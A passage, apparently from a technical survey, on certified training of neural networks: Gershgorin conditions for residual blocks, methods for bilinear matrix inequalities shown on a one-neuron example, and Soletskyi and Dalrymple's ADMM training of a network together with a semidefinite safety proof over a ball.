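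Residual networks are harder because their shortcut connections add a corner block to the matrix, so it is no longer block-tridiagonal. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, handle residual blocks with several inner layers using Gershgorin's theorem. The theorem bounds the distance from each eigenvalue to some diagonal entry by the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If every diagonal entry has the required sign and is larger in absolute value than that sum, every eigenvalue has the required sign too. This gives closed-form conditions on the weights. For ReLU, for example, the absolute weights entering each inner neuron must sum to less than 2.

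The row-sum formulas are severely restrictive. Take a block without a shortcut, with n inputs, n neurons and output weights v. Let its weight matrix be s times an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have size 1/√n. The true Lipschitz constant is sv, and LipSDP allows it to reach 1 when L = 1. The row sums limit it to 1/√n, which is 0.125 for n = 64. Juston and colleagues report the same effect in their own networks, where the formulas over-constrain the system and suppress the nonlinear part, so the network behaves almost like a linear map.

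### General methods for bilinear inequalities

These formulas depend on LipSDP's structure, in which each row of weights is multiplied by only one multiplier. General algorithms handle other BMIs by solving a sequence of SDPs. We can compare these algorithms on the single neuron. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from (w, v) to (1.5, 1.5), the certificate requires wv ≤ 1, and the search starts at the certified point (2, ½). The certified point with the lowest loss is (1, 1).

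**Alternation** optimises one unknown while holding the other fixed, then swaps them. With v = ½, the best w is 1.5, and with w = 1.5, the best v is ⅔. Neither unknown can then improve alone, so the method stops at (1.5, 0.67). The squared distance from this point to the target is 0.69, compared with 0.5 from (1, 1). The point is not a local minimum, because moving both unknowns together would reduce the distance.

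**Convex–concave linearisation** writes the product as a difference of two convex functions, 4wv = (w + v)² − (w − v)². Only the subtracted square causes trouble, and a square always lies above its tangents. Let d be the current value of w − v. Replacing the square by its tangent at d gives the convex constraint

(w + v)² ≤ 4 + 2d(w − v) − d².

Every point that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies wv ≤ 1, and the current point still satisfies the new constraint. From (2, ½), the method moves to (1.375, 0.625), then to (1.1875, 0.8125), halving w − v each time, and converges to (1, 1). With matrices, the Schur complement turns the new constraint into an LMI.

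**Iterative convex overbounding** uses the inequality behind the fixed matrix G in the 2026 paper *Communication-Aware Dissipative Output Feedback Control*. In this example, the inequality is (w + gv)² ≤ 4g. Resetting g to w/v after every step makes the bound exact at the current point, so the next solution cannot be worse. The first step uses g = 4, which gives w + 4v ≤ 4 and leads to (1.29, 0.68). The method is linearisation with a particular scaling. The bound discards the term (w − gv)², and setting g = w/v makes both this term and its tangent zero at the current point.

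**Penalised relaxation** doesn't need a certified starting point. To keep their lifted relaxation from returning weights that have no proof, Kheirandishfard and colleagues add a penalty to the objective that depends on the lifted matrix X and an initial guess x₀:

η(tr X − 2x₀ᵀx + ‖x₀‖²) = η(tr X − ‖x‖²) + η‖x − x₀‖².

The first term on the right is zero only if X = xxᵀ, and the second keeps the solution near the guess. They prove that the result satisfies the BMI if the guess is close enough to the feasible set, the penalty is suitable and a regularity condition holds. In the example, starting from x₀ = (2, ½) with a penalty of η = ¼ gives about (1.40, 1.02), whose product, 1.43, violates the limit. With η = 1 the result is about (1.60, 0.62), whose product is 1. The method can then repeat with this point as the new guess.

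None of these methods proves that its answer is the best one. Each step also requires solving an SDP with all the weights as unknowns, and a training loss on data would need its own convex approximation at every step.

### A proof over a whole ball

The training methods described so far all limit the Lipschitz constant, which gives the same guarantee at every input. Soletskyi and Dalrymple instead train a network together with a proof about one specific region. Their motivation is control, where a safety claim has to hold over the whole set of safe states, not just near a few data points.

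Soletskyi and Dalrymple use the Adversarial Spheres dataset, the two concentric spheres from the previous section. A proof that the score is at most zero on the whole unit ball shows that the network correctly classifies every point of the inner sphere. They report that ordinary training to perfect accuracy leaves many points inside the ball with a positive score. When an ordinarily trained classifier becomes safe, its weights are so large that neither α-CROWN nor an SDP can prove its safety.

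They first compare the bounds on random networks with d inputs and h neurons per layer. Each weight is uniform between −1/√a and 1/√a, where a is the number of inputs to its layer. As d and h grow in a fixed ratio, the semidefinite bound is O(1 + ε) on a ball of radius ε and O(ε√d) on a box of half-width ε. For one hidden layer without biases, they show that the bounds from the linear program and α-CROWN are at least of order εd on both the ball and the box.

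Two details of the proofs weaken this comparison. The linear bound for the ball first encloses the ball in a box, which makes the range of every neuron too wide. Computing the ranges on the ball itself would reduce the bound's growth from εd to ε√d. The semidefinite bound follows from multiplying the layers' spectral norms, so this product alone would give the same orders. The theorem explains why linear relaxations fail on large regions, but it doesn't show that an SDP gives a tighter bound than the product of norms.

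In the measurements at radius 1, α-CROWN's gap was about ten times the SDP's in almost all cases. The SDP's gap grew with d on the box but hardly at all on the ball. Both gaps were much wider for trained networks than for random ones.

For training, they use the dual of the lifted SDP, so the problem becomes

minimise loss(θ) subject to aᵀy + c ≤ 0 and 𝒜ᵀ(y) − C = S ⪰ 0,

where θ stands for the weights and y for the multipliers. The matrices behind 𝒜 and C contain the weights, so 𝒜ᵀ(y) contains the bilinear products. The ADMM scheme runs as follows:

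1. Compute the best y from a system of linear equations.
2. Compute the best S by taking the eigenvalues of a matrix and setting the negative ones to zero.
3. Update the prices on the matrix equation.
4. If the matrix equation still has an error above a tolerance δ, return to step 1 without changing the weights.
5. Update the slack in the requirement aᵀy + c ≤ 0.
6. Update the price on that requirement.
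7. Take one gradient step on the weights, recompute the matrices and return to step 1.

Together, the first four steps approximately solve the SDP for the current network. Each round takes on the order of n³ operations for an n × n matrix.

The tolerance δ is critical. If it is too large, the bound used in training becomes inaccurate and the network ends up unsafe. If it is too small, training spends almost all its time refining the proof and barely changes the weights. Soletskyi and Dalrymple tuned δ and four other settings by automated search and report the best run for each size. Because the bound is imprecise during training, they recompute it at the end with a standard SDP solver, and the guarantee depends on that final result.

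The networks have two hidden layers. Every network in the table passed the check, which corresponds to a recall of 1.0 on the inner class. Times are in seconds on a laptop processor.

| Inputs | Neurons per layer | Accuracy | Training | Final SDP | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0.918 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.934 | 22 | 3 | 106 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.969 | 48 | 2.4 | 7,484 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.930 | 206 | 10.4 | timed out |
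| 40 | 120 | 0.918 | 1,209 | 163 | timed out |

α,β-CROWN is as fast as the SDP with five inputs and thousands of times slower with ten, because the number of cases it has to split grows exponentially. Accuracy shows no clear decline with size. But half of the data lie on the inner sphere, where the network makes no errors, so an accuracy of 0.918 means that it misclassifies about 16% of the outer sphere. A network that always answers "inner" would also be safe, with an accuracy of 0.5.

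When boxes replace the balls, the method fails as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy falls from 0.986 with two inputs to 0.881 with three, 0.825 with four and 0.617 with five, even with 20,000 iterations. Soletskyi and Dalrymple suspect that the semidefinite bound becomes too loose to guide training, since its gap on boxes grows with the number of inputs. They suggest tighter relaxations with higher-order products, or splitting the region into cases. The motivating application was training a controller together with its Lyapunov function, which their paper proposes but does not carry out.

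For the ball, a Lipschitz limit could give the same guarantee. If a network has a proven constant L and f(0) ≤ −L, then f(x) ≤ f(0) + L‖x‖ ≤ 0 on the whole unit ball. The function ‖x‖ − 1 meets this condition with L = 1 and separates the two spheres. A very wide ReLU layer whose neurons point evenly in all directions computes a multiple of ‖x‖. With 40 inputs and equal multipliers, LipSDP overestimates its Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 1.25. Under a proven limit of 1, the score on the outer sphere, whose radius is 1.3, would be 1.3/1.25 − 1 ≈ 0.04, still positive. A direct parameterisation could therefore solve this task in principle, though with a thin margin. The argument fails for boxes, because their corners lie much further from the centre than their faces.

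### Guarantee, scale and conservatism

| Method | What the proof covers when training stops | Largest test described above | What the method gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, fixed multipliers | the copy W̄, not W | 196 inputs, 50 neurons | networks that need other multipliers |
| Barrier | the current network | GAN discriminator for 18 × 18 images | nothing beyond LipSDP if the multipliers are free |
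| Equilibrium networks | any parameter values | convolutional network on SVHN | evaluation without solving an equation |
| LipKernel | any parameter values | convolutional layers | possibly some admissible image filters |
| Gershgorin formulas | any parameter values | residual blocks | most of the nonlinearity |
| Linearisation, overbounding | every iterate after a certified start | not tested here on networks | answers far from the starting point |
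| Soletskyi and Dalrymple | the final network, after a separate SDP | 40 inputs, 240 neurons | safety on the outer sphere, and accuracy on boxes |

The difference in scale comes mainly from the structure of the matrix. LipSDP's matrix splits into a small condition for each layer, each with an explicit solution or a quick factorisation. The proof for a region also involves the biases, the multipliers of the input set and several multipliers for each row of weights. Soletskyi and Dalrymple therefore work with the whole matrix, which has 281 rows for their largest network, and compute all its eigenvalues in every round.
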